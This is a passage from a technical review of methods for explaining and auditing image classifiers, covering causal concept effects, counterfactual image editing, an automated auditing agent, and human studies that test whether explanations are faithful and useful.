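Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. If the classes were equal in size and the network labelled every bar correctly, Cramér's V between colour and label would be 0.8, a very strong association. But swapping the colours did not change the network's predictions, so it was not using colour. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, probably because colour and class were correlated.

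They define the causal concept effect of a concept $C$ on the classifier's output $f(I)$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means that somebody puts the concept into the image, as opposed to selecting images that already have it. In practice, the user makes a second version of every photograph, with the concept added or removed, and averages the differences in score. Here is an invented example for the stripe and the ambulance score:

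| Photograph | Original | Score with stripe | Score without stripe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With stripe | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | With stripe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | With stripe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Without stripe | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Without stripe | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Without stripe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Before editing, the photographs with a stripe score 0.90 on average and those without score 0.30, a gap of 0.60. The average effect of the stripe is 0.20. The remaining 0.40 comes from other differences between the two groups, such as flashing lights.

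The average also doesn't show how much the stripe's effect varies between photographs. The stripe adds 0.50 to the scores of photographs 2 and 5 and almost nothing to the rest, so the auditor should look at what those two have in common. A different sample could also give a different average. If every photograph showed an ambulance with its lights on, for instance, the stripe might have no effect.

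*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) extends the causal concept effect to properties that vary by degree. Gradual edits to an image show how the classifier's output changes as the property shifts. One test used images of cats and dogs in which fur colour was correlated with the label.

### What has to be assumed

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions that must hold for an edit to isolate a concept. Besides the classifier, the framework needs a list of concepts, a causal model of how they influence one another, and a generator that turns concept values into an image.

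The listed concepts must be independent of everything left off the list. Suppose that striped ambulances in the training photographs nearly always have a light on the roof, and that "light" is not on the list. The generator may then learn to draw a light whenever the user asks for a stripe. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, make the more general point that a generator that ignores causal structure reproduces the data as observed rather than showing what an intervention would do. The list should also include the concepts the classifier actually uses, because a list of only those that ought to matter could hide a spurious cue.

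The causal model determines which other features should change along with the concept. Bjøru and colleagues studied a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as attractive or not. For young women without make-up whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, adding make-up changed the label with probability 0.41 if the make-up could also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. This estimates the total effect of make-up. With those features held fixed, the probability was 0.35, which estimates the direct effect.

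They also tested an age classifier. They took faces that it labelled young, added a concept, and measured how often the label changed to old. Adding grey hair changed the label for 32% of the faces (58% of the men and 18% of the women), while adding glasses changed it for 0.2%. However, the images with grey hair were of poorer quality than the others, which may have contributed to the result. Giving the same people another unusual hair colour would show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

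Image edits and TCAV gave conflicting results on how arched eyebrows affect the attractiveness label. For men labelled unattractive, the TCAV score was 0.98, close to the maximum. But among the young men, drawing arched eyebrows changed the label for only 0.3%, while removing them changed it for 21%. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that features that often accompany arched eyebrows distorted the TCAV score. The edits could also be misleading, because the researchers checked only by eye that the generator changed nothing but the eyebrows.

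### Searching a generator for changes that matter

An auditor with no hypothesis can use a generator to find image changes that alter the class score. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a generator to redraw each image so that the classifier gives the copy nearly the same output as the original. Training requires a large set of images, and it uses the classifier's gradients, so the auditor needs white-box access.

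The generator draws each image from a long list of numbers. StylEx raises and lowers each number in turn, redraws the images, and selects the number with the largest average effect on the class score. It then sets aside the images for which changing that number had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest. A person looks at the redrawn images to see what each selected number controls, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

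Changing up to ten of these attributes flipped the label of 94% of faces in a test of perceived age, 91% of plant leaves labelled healthy or sick, and 100% of retinal scans. It flipped only 25% of cat and dog images, but changing 40 attributes raised this to 94%. Training the generator without the classifier made little difference for faces, but reduced the share of retinal scans flipped from 100% to zero. That generator produced only healthy eyes, so changing its numbers could not add a sign of disease.

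A high flip rate is not necessarily a problem. If the edits make a cat look like a dog, a good classifier should change its answer. Flips are a concern when the edited attribute should not matter. For example, when people described the attribute with the greatest effect on perceived age, they all used the word "glasses".

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, need only score access. Their generator, a diffusion autoencoder, summarises the content of an image in about 512 numbers. They make many small random changes to the numbers for one source image, redraw it each time and record the classifier's score. A small second network learns to predict the results, and its gradient gives the direction that most reduces

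$$f(\tilde x) + \lambda\, s(x, \tilde x),$$

where $f(\tilde x)$ is the score of the original class for the changed image $\tilde x$, $s$ measures how different that image looks from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ balances the two. They then move other images in the same direction, choosing the distance for each image separately.

A direction found from a single photograph flipped 96% of the age labels and 97.5% of the smile labels in a collection of celebrity faces. For five findings in chest X-rays, the flip rates ranged from 75% to 91%. Directions found from five source photographs had almost the same flip rate for age, averaging 96.4%. The method still needs a generator trained on many similar images, and for the X-rays the researchers had to train one themselves.

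The same global direction can produce different visible changes in different images. One age direction altered the skin and mouth of one woman but the upper lip of two men, perhaps because older men in the data more often have moustaches. Directions from different source photographs also changed the same face in different ways. The method therefore shows that a classifier's decisions can be flipped consistently, but it does not identify a concept that explains them. Similarly, *GLANCE* (2022) uses interventions to build a graph of how a generator's hidden features influence one another, but does not name those features.

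### From edited images to rules in words

Zablocki and colleagues' method, GIFT, uses a language model to identify candidate concepts from captions of the edits that flipped each image's label. It then uses another model to detect each concept in real images and drops concepts that have little association with the classifier's labels. This avoids many computationally intensive edits, but it would also drop the bag and the long hair from the earlier example, where only their combination determined the label.

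GIFT adds each remaining concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The main measure is the share of images whose label changes in the expected direction. With a threshold of 0.5, that would be two of the six photographs in the stripe example. Subtracting the share whose label changes in the opposite direction gives the causal concept effect on the labels.

Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers of simple computer-generated scenes, each to detect something specific, such as a purple object. GIFT ranked the correct rule first for 11 of them. The other classifier looked for red metal objects, but the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately. When tested by hand, the combination had an effect of 61.6%, compared with 42.9% for "red object" and 11.6% for "metal object".

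If the classifiers in this test followed their rules and the edits worked perfectly, the correct rule would have an effect of 100%, but the measured effects ranged from 24% to 72%. They were lowest for "metal object" and "rubber object", presumably because a scene often contains several of these and the editor missed some. The ranking of concepts is therefore more reliable than the size of any one effect, and an auditor should not dismiss a concept because its effect is only 24%.

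Glasses had the strongest effect of any single concept on an age classifier for celebrity faces. Adding or removing them changed the label in the expected direction for 16% of images and in the opposite direction for 4.5%. Changing the hairline did so for 5%, and changing both did so for 25.4%. Bjøru and colleagues found a figure of 0.2% for glasses, but they tested a different classifier and counted only faces whose label changed from young to old when glasses were added.

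A harder test used a classifier that predicts, from a photograph taken from a car, whether the car can turn right. Its developers had planted a bias by labelling images with vehicles in the left lane "cannot turn right". GIFT returned three explanations: dense traffic (53%), dense traffic in the left lane (47%) and dense traffic close to the car (29%). Participants in an earlier study had missed the bias, and so did methods in which a language model proposed hypotheses without seeing edited images. But the top explanation sounds reasonable, so an auditor could easily have stopped there. The auditor could check whether the lane matters by adding traffic only to the right-hand lanes.

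### An agent that checks its own conclusions

An agent built on a language model can also design the experiments. MAIA, from 2024, proposes hypotheses about a vision model and tests them with tools that generate and edit images. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built on it to create SAIA, which adds a test of its own conclusion. Given a class such as "vase", SAIA works as follows:

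1. It retrieves the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores for the class.
2. It proposes attributes that might explain the scores, such as flowers in the vase.
3. It writes code to generate or edit images with and without each attribute, then reads the scores.
4. It states a conclusion.
5. A separate language model writes prompts for ten new images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 include the object.
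6. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA looks for what the exceptions have in common and returns to step 2.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. When it tested this on new images, the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3. The agent needs access only to the model's scores, but it can test only attributes that its image tools can draw.

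### The benchmark of 130 models

To test SAIA against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 models that each rely on a chosen attribute. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. For example, a bird detector gives its full score only if the bird is on a beach, and a reduced score otherwise. The attributes are of 18 kinds, apparently counted as five colours, two materials, six settings, two genders, two age groups and one group of object states, such as an open umbrella.

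A parameter, α, sets the strength of the reliance, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text calls α a "multiplication factor", which would make 0.9 a weak reliance because the model would keep 90% of its score, yet it also states that higher values mean stronger reliance. The appendix mostly treats α as the size of the reduction, with accuracy falling as α rises, but one line describes α = 1.0 as "no discount". The most consistent reading is that the model multiplies the score by 1 − α. A score of 0.8 for a bird away from the beach would then become 0.08 at α = 0.9 and 0.4 at α = 0.5, the two values in the experiments.

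The main measure was how well a description predicted which of 20 generated images would score high and which low. SAIA's average rose over successive rounds and approached the true description's. It was higher than those of a MAIA-style agent and a method that only describes high-scoring images. This measure favors SAIA because SAIA keeps revising until it passes a similar test. However, SAIA also beat the best of ten independent MAIA-style agents, chosen by the same measure, so the improvement does not come only from having more attempts.

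A language model also compared each description with the true one. At one of the two strengths, it picked SAIA's description over each alternative about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

Ten more models each depended on two attributes. When a model required both attributes, as with a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four of five cases and the MAIA-style agent in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five cases. Li and colleagues think SAIA tends to stop after finding one, but in three of the five cases it found neither. For the bench, it settled on traditional park benches in natural settings, which are often wooden. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so an agent built on a current model would probably do better.

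### Teachers, pedestrians and real photographs

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, a network that locates objects in images and is used in driving research. For CLIP, the score was how closely an image matched a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist". After SAIA had reached its conclusions, the researchers checked them on real photographs with and without each attribute:

| Model and class | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
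|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Angled or rear view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

The gap for teachers shrank from 0.05 to 0.02 on real photographs, and it is hard to tell whether 0.02 is a meaningful difference without knowing how much the scores vary. Relying on a classroom may not be a mistake, since people also use the surroundings to recognise a teacher.

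The result for pedestrians is more worrying, because a car must also detect people who cross away from a crosswalk. The gap doubled from 0.21 to 0.42 on real photographs. But the researchers selected these photographs rather than editing them, so the comparison again shows only an association. People away from a crosswalk may be further from the camera, partly hidden behind parked cars or in poorer light. Painting out the crosswalk beneath the same pedestrians would separate its effect from the effects of these other differences.

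Generated images have a similar weakness, because two images generated from different prompts can differ in many ways besides the attribute. The images that DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues' method, generates for a class can also differ in this way. SAIA can also edit a single photograph, which makes the comparison fairer if the edit works.

### Edits that change something else

An edit can appear to change only the intended feature and still alter other parts of the image. When Sobieski and Biecek moved a smiling face along the smile direction, only the mouth seemed to change. Subtracting one image from the other revealed further changes to the eyes, the nose and a hair clip.

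Broad concepts are particularly hard to isolate. The generator used by Bjøru and colleagues represents age only as "young" or "old", so adding glasses to someone close to the boundary may also make the person look slightly younger or older. If the label then changes, the explanation will attribute the change to the glasses, even if the change in apparent age caused it.

Passing an image through a generator can change its score even when no concept is edited. A user can measure this effect by redrawing every photograph without changing any concept. If the average ambulance score falls from 0.90 to 0.84 after redrawing, and to 0.80 after redrawing without the stripe, the stripe accounts for only 0.04 of the total fall of 0.10. Someone who does not know the scores should also compare the pairs of images and discard any with visible differences other than the intended edit.

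An agent can detect some of these failures. In one experiment, Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with empty text, so the generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and ignored the pictures or changed its approach. In another experiment, they biased the generator towards drawing men or women while SAIA examined a tie detector that relied on men. SAIA found the reliance at every level of bias, but took more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, probably because it needed pictures of women for comparison and had to get them another way, such as by editing a photograph.

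### Hypotheses that the agent never proposes

An experiment can test only the attributes that a person or model suggests. SAIA's instructions list kinds of bias to consider, including settings, age and gender, and give white dogs and surfboards on beaches as examples. Most of the planted attributes in the benchmark fall into the same categories, so the results provide little evidence of how often the agent would find a more unusual attribute, such as a scanner mark. The agent also did worse when the planted reliance went against stereotype, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's expectations.

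GIFT depends less on such expectations because its hypotheses come from edits that changed the classifier's prediction. But its generator must be able to draw the relevant feature, and the caption must mention it. An auditor can reduce the risk of missing a cue by adding hypotheses from other sources, such as the rare clusters that ACE discards or groups of images that the classifier gets wrong. The auditor can test some of these hypotheses without a generator. For example, to find out whether a copyright tag matters, the auditor can paste a real tag onto photographs without one and, as a control, paste an equally large piece of unrelated text onto copies of the same photographs.

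## Checking whether an explanation is correct and useful

An edited photograph can show whether a copyright tag raises the score for "horse", but it tests only one claim. A global explanation usually makes many claims, so the user also needs to know how well the whole explanation describes the classifier and whether it helps anyone. Four checks work for almost any method:

1. Predict the classifier's labels on held-out images from the explanation alone. The explanation fails if the predictions are little better than a trivial rule, such as always naming the most common class.
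2. Run the method again with another sample of images, another random seed and, if it uses labelled concepts, another concept dataset. The explanation fails if its leading concepts change.
3. Run the method on networks with a planted bias and on networks without it. The method fails if it misses the bias, or if it reports the bias in a network that lacks it.
4. Ask people to predict the classifier's labels, some after studying the explanation and some without it. The explanation fails if it does not make them more accurate.

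Planting a bias requires training networks, so an outside auditor would have to do this with a public network similar to the company's. The result shows how far to trust the method, but not whether its explanation of the company's classifier is correct.

### Predicting labels from the explanation

The person making the predictions should not see the classifier's output until they have written down an answer for every image. They then compare their answers with the labels the classifier assigned, including the incorrect ones. The agent built by Li and colleagues makes a similar prediction about which of 20 new images will score high. The two fidelity ratios of Vasu and colleagues measure only how blurring objects changes the score of a single photograph.

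Suppose a set of rules covers 85% of images and agrees with the classifier on 75% of those it covers. On 400 held-out photographs, half labelled ambulance and half labelled moving van, the results might look like this:

| Classifier's label | Rules predict ambulance | Rules predict van | No rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 95 | 75 | 30 |
| Moving van | 10 | 160 | 30 |

The rules cover 340 of the 400 photographs (85%) and agree with the classifier on 255, which is 64% of all 400. It would therefore be wrong to say that the rules explain 85% of the classifier's behaviour. Tossing a coin for every photograph would match the classifier about 50% of the time, and using the rules where they apply and a coin elsewhere would match it about 71% of the time.

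The table also shows that the rules are right 90% of the time when they predict "ambulance" but only 68% of the time when they predict "van", so at least one van rule must be too broad. If "wheel and window" accounts for 100 of the van predictions and only 45 of those are right, deleting that rule raises agreement on the covered photographs from 75% to 87.5% but lowers coverage from 85% to 60%. The user should report both numbers, because improving one can worsen the other.

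High agreement can also be uninformative. If an ambulance classifier is 95% accurate, the dictionary definition of an ambulance will predict about 95% of the classifier's labels without explaining how it works. The user should therefore calculate agreement separately for the images that the classifier gets wrong, because the definition would fail on them.

### Repeating the run with other images

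Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much explanations depend on the images with labelled concepts. They explained a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene, using two parts of the Broden collection, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Their simplest method fitted a linear model to predict the network's label for each image from the concepts people had marked in it.

Explanations of the same network differed depending on whether they were produced with images from ADE20K or Pascal. For a hockey arena, the leading concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but "plaything" and road with Pascal. For a cornfield, they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20K, but tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images, and Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep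 on a bed.

TCAV's concept vectors also changed. For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, barely more than expected from random directions in a layer of 512 units. The vectors still recognised their concepts well within their own dataset, so a user who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed the change.

The datasets also limited how good any explanation could be. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with one trained to reproduce the network's own labels, using only the images in one dataset. The new layer matched the original on 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. The original layer would have scored 100% with the same activations, so the shortfall reflects how poorly these images represent the ones the network was trained on. They call these figures upper bounds for concept explanations,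 which is too strict because a simpler model can sometimes generalise better from few images. A low figure is still a good reason to look for a more suitable dataset.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) found in *Concept activation vectors* that concept vectors can depend strongly on which kind of non-concept images the user picks, a choice that is often arbitrary. Adding more images of the same kind does not solve this problem. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the vectors vary less as the number of random images grows, but their result applies to images from one source.

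*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* compared the most frequent explanations from two separate samples of the same behaviour, such as one kind of mistake. In most cases the top explanations were the same in both samples, which would be very unlikely by chance given the thousands of possible explanations. This shows only that the samples were large enough to give consistent results, because both came from the same source.

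It makes sense to run the method on each half of the main sample separately, and then on photographs from another source. If the two halves give different concepts, the sample is too small or the method is unstable. If the halves give the same concepts but the outside photographs give different ones, the explanation holds only for images like those in the main sample, and the report on the classifier should state that limit.

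### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet first and uses it to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this when toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's activations and measured average precision, which is 100% if every image with the concept ranks above every image without it. After adjusting for how common each concept and class was, they got these medians:

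| Dataset | Concepts | Classes they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

For each of ten scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. For kitchens and bathrooms, all five were harder. "Kitchen" scored 33.9%, for example, while "stove" scored 18.2% and "refrigerator" 8.8%.

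They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but this seems too strict. The scene network was trained directly on the scenes, whereas some concept classifiers may have had little more than ten positive examples. A network can also combine weak evidence, so it might recognise a bathroom from uncertain signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub. If a concept is hard to learn, that is a reason to test it by removing the object from some photographs and seeing whether the score falls.

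A network does not necessarily use a concept that is easy to detect. Ranking concepts by how accurately a linear classifier detects them therefore produces false positives, as *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations reveal a spurious cue to someone who is not looking for it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each set they added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they measured

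$$P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $j$ is the class with the cue and $x^{+}$ is the image $x$ after adding the cue. This is the share of other images that switch to class $j$. Networks above 0.85 counted as biased, and networks below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

The first test compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, on a scale where two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. On hand X-rays with the tag, SmoothGrad's maps scored 0.66 for biased networks and 0.53 for normal networks, which ignored the tag, so a user could easily and wrongly conclude that a normal network relied on it. For the blurred background, the score was only 0.20 even when the network relied on the blur.

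TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested them as concepts. When they tested only the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, the scores of biased and normal networks did not differ significantly, so someone who did not think to test the tag would have missed the bias.

ACE does not reliably solve this problem, even though it proposes its own concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images examined and did not work for the stripes or the blur. If all 50 of ACE's images carried the tag, about 12 would give a clean segment, and ACE's rule against rare clusters would probably discard those segments.

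Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Biased network, not told | Biased network, told |
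|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the biased network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for unsuspected cues. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, because people who had not been told about possible cues still rated the biased network one point lower than the normal one when they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV. These explanations seem to have made them less confident in the network, but not enough to reject it.

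A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It evaluates methods by comparing their explanations of networks with and without the cue. This shows whether an explanation contains information about the cue, but a user normally has no second network to compare. A 2024 survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, still describes complex cues as hard to detect with standard explanation software and notes that deciding which features are spurious requires knowledge of the subject.

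### How many normal networks to compare

Two networks trained in the same way from different random starts can also produce different explanations, so one biased network and one normal one are not enough. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 normal networks and compared them with 24 altered ones. For an explanation $z$ of an altered network and explanations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the normal ones, they computed

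$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)},$$

where $d$ measures how different two pictures look to a person. A value of 1 means that the altered network's explanation is no more unusual than a normal network's. A method detected an altered network if its average $A$ over 50 images was higher than that of every normal network.

All five methods detected the networks trained on very noisy images, but those networks were noticeably less accurate anyway. The methods often missed subtler changes. Four networks were trained on images with the class number printed in a corner, and only integrated gradients detected all four. Guided backpropagation detected two, and the other methods detected one each. Three more networks were each trained without images of one class, such as backpacks. No method detected these, even though each network got every image of its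 missing class wrong.

In a practical version of this check, a colleague trains ten networks, plants the cue in five, and hands over all ten without saying which five have it. Someone who picked five at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right.

### Why a planted bias is a weak test

A planted bias is usually much stronger than a natural one. Adebayo and colleagues' biased networks changed their prediction on more than 85% of images when the cue appeared, and the networks in SECA's tests could predict gender almost perfectly from the stamped text. In a set of 50 photographs, a cue that changes 90% of labels will change about 45, while a natural cue that changes 5% will change only two or three, which a user could easily attribute to chance.

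Planted cues also tend to be simple. A tag or patch looks nearly the same in every image and has no connection with the class, so anyone who notices it will recognise it as a problem. Natural cues vary more and often appear with legitimate evidence, as snow does with ski resorts. Researchers who plant a cue also tend to choose one their method can express. Hinns and Martens, for instance, put "watermark" on the list of names before testing whether their method could find it.

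In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted several kinds of bias in an ImageNet network and found that the more realistic ones were much weaker. Pasting in a patch, such as a smiley face, produced the intended wrong label 92–98% of the time. Natural objects, such as a fork meant to produce the label "cicada", did so only 31–43% of the time, although the researchers had altered about twice as many training images for each.

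Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that generate or select pictures to reveal what triggers a wrong label. Participants looked at the pictures and picked the trigger from eight options. On average, no method led them to the right answer more than half of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method worked in general for biases triggered by the overall style of an image. Casper and colleagues warn that real debugging may be much harder than this test. They also doubt that failing the test proves a method worthless, because the test covers only 12 biases and the results may depend on the wording of the survey.

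A method that misses an obvious planted cue is still a poor choice for finding a similar but weaker one. A pass is more meaningful if the user plants the same cue at several strengths and records where the method stops finding it. The 130 models built by Li and colleagues have an adjustable cue strength. The cue should also resemble the one that matters in practice. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods for reducing reliance on spurious cues in one benchmark can do poorly in another, and recommended choosing the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. The same advice seems sensible for explanation methods. For example, an auditor worried that a classifier relies on blue sky would learn more by planting a change in the weather than a smiley face.

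### Whether people predict the classifier better

An explanation can be accurate but useless to its readers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured usefulness directly, using experiments that CRAFT's developers later adopted. They recruited 1,150 people online. Each person saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. Participants repeated this twice with new images. Showing maps during the test could have given away the answers.

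One group saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions without using the classifier, to test whether any picture would help just by making people pay more attention. These maps did not help. On the task with two species of fox, this group's accuracy in the last session was 48.5%, compared with 58.8% for people who saw no map.

Real explanations helped most when the classifier had a simple bias. On the husky and wolf images, where the classifier relied on the background, participants' accuracy in the last session was 62.9% without an explanation and 84.1% with Grad-CAM. On the leaves, it was 78.6% without an explanation and 86.3% with SmoothGrad. No method significantly helped people predict the classifier's mistakes on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap can show that the ears matter but not which shape of ear, so it fails when both classes have similar-looking parts.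 Their measurements support this, since maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

One study compared how useful explanation methods were to people with how well they did on a common automatic test, which deletes the pixels an explanation ranks as most important and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Methods that did better on this test were not more useful to people, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. Good results from deleting pixels or concepts therefore can't replace a test with people.

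Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a similar study of concept lists with 125 people. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and the software used the ticks to calculate which of four scenes the network would choose. Another group saw ten example images of each scene instead.

| Explanation | Share of concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
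| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the right answer, so every wrong prediction in the first three rows came from people misjudging which concepts were present. Most groups had only about 25 people, and results varied widely from person to person, so the lead of concepts over examples could be due to chance. No group worked without an explanation, so the study does not show that either kind helped.

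The researchers suggest a limit of 32 concepts, largely because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with eight, but took nearly three times as long. Eight is therefore a better starting point, and adding more is worthwhile only if they improve the explanation's agreement with the classifier on held-out images.

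### Evaluations from 2026

Newer studies mostly confirm that explanations can look better than they are. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* analysed answers from 377 people about features of six vision transformers. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but those features were the hardest to locate, and people agreed least about their meaning.

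The same paper revises some earlier results. In the older test, people choose which of two images activates a feature, after seeing examples that explain the feature. When the researchers replaced the most informative examples with images that revealed almost nothing, people should have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer. An earlier study had rated the ResNet-50 as easier to interpret, by 83% to 80%, but the transformer scores higher when both are measured from these baselines. Any test with people therefore needs a group that sees an uninformative explanation.

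Studies outside image classification have found similar results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations that give a range of changes that would alter a decision improved people's understanding compared with no explanation, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people could imitate the system. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the effects of explanations vary and can run counter to people's actual performance.

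Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier, but their preferences don't show whether an explanation is correct or useful. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,700 judgements of explanations from concept bottleneck models, with three people comparing each pair. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs. Participants also saw the true class, so they may have preferred explanations that described the object well over ones that exposed a mistake.

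Some researchers use AI models in place of human participants to save money. Casper and colleagues tried this with CLIP and found it less accurate than people at identifying planted triggers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model, by contrast, can predict the classifier's output correctly without relying on the explanation. To check, the user can swap the explanations of two classes, so that the one for ambulances describes vans. If the language model's predictions stay just as accurate, they came from its own knowledge of the vehicles.
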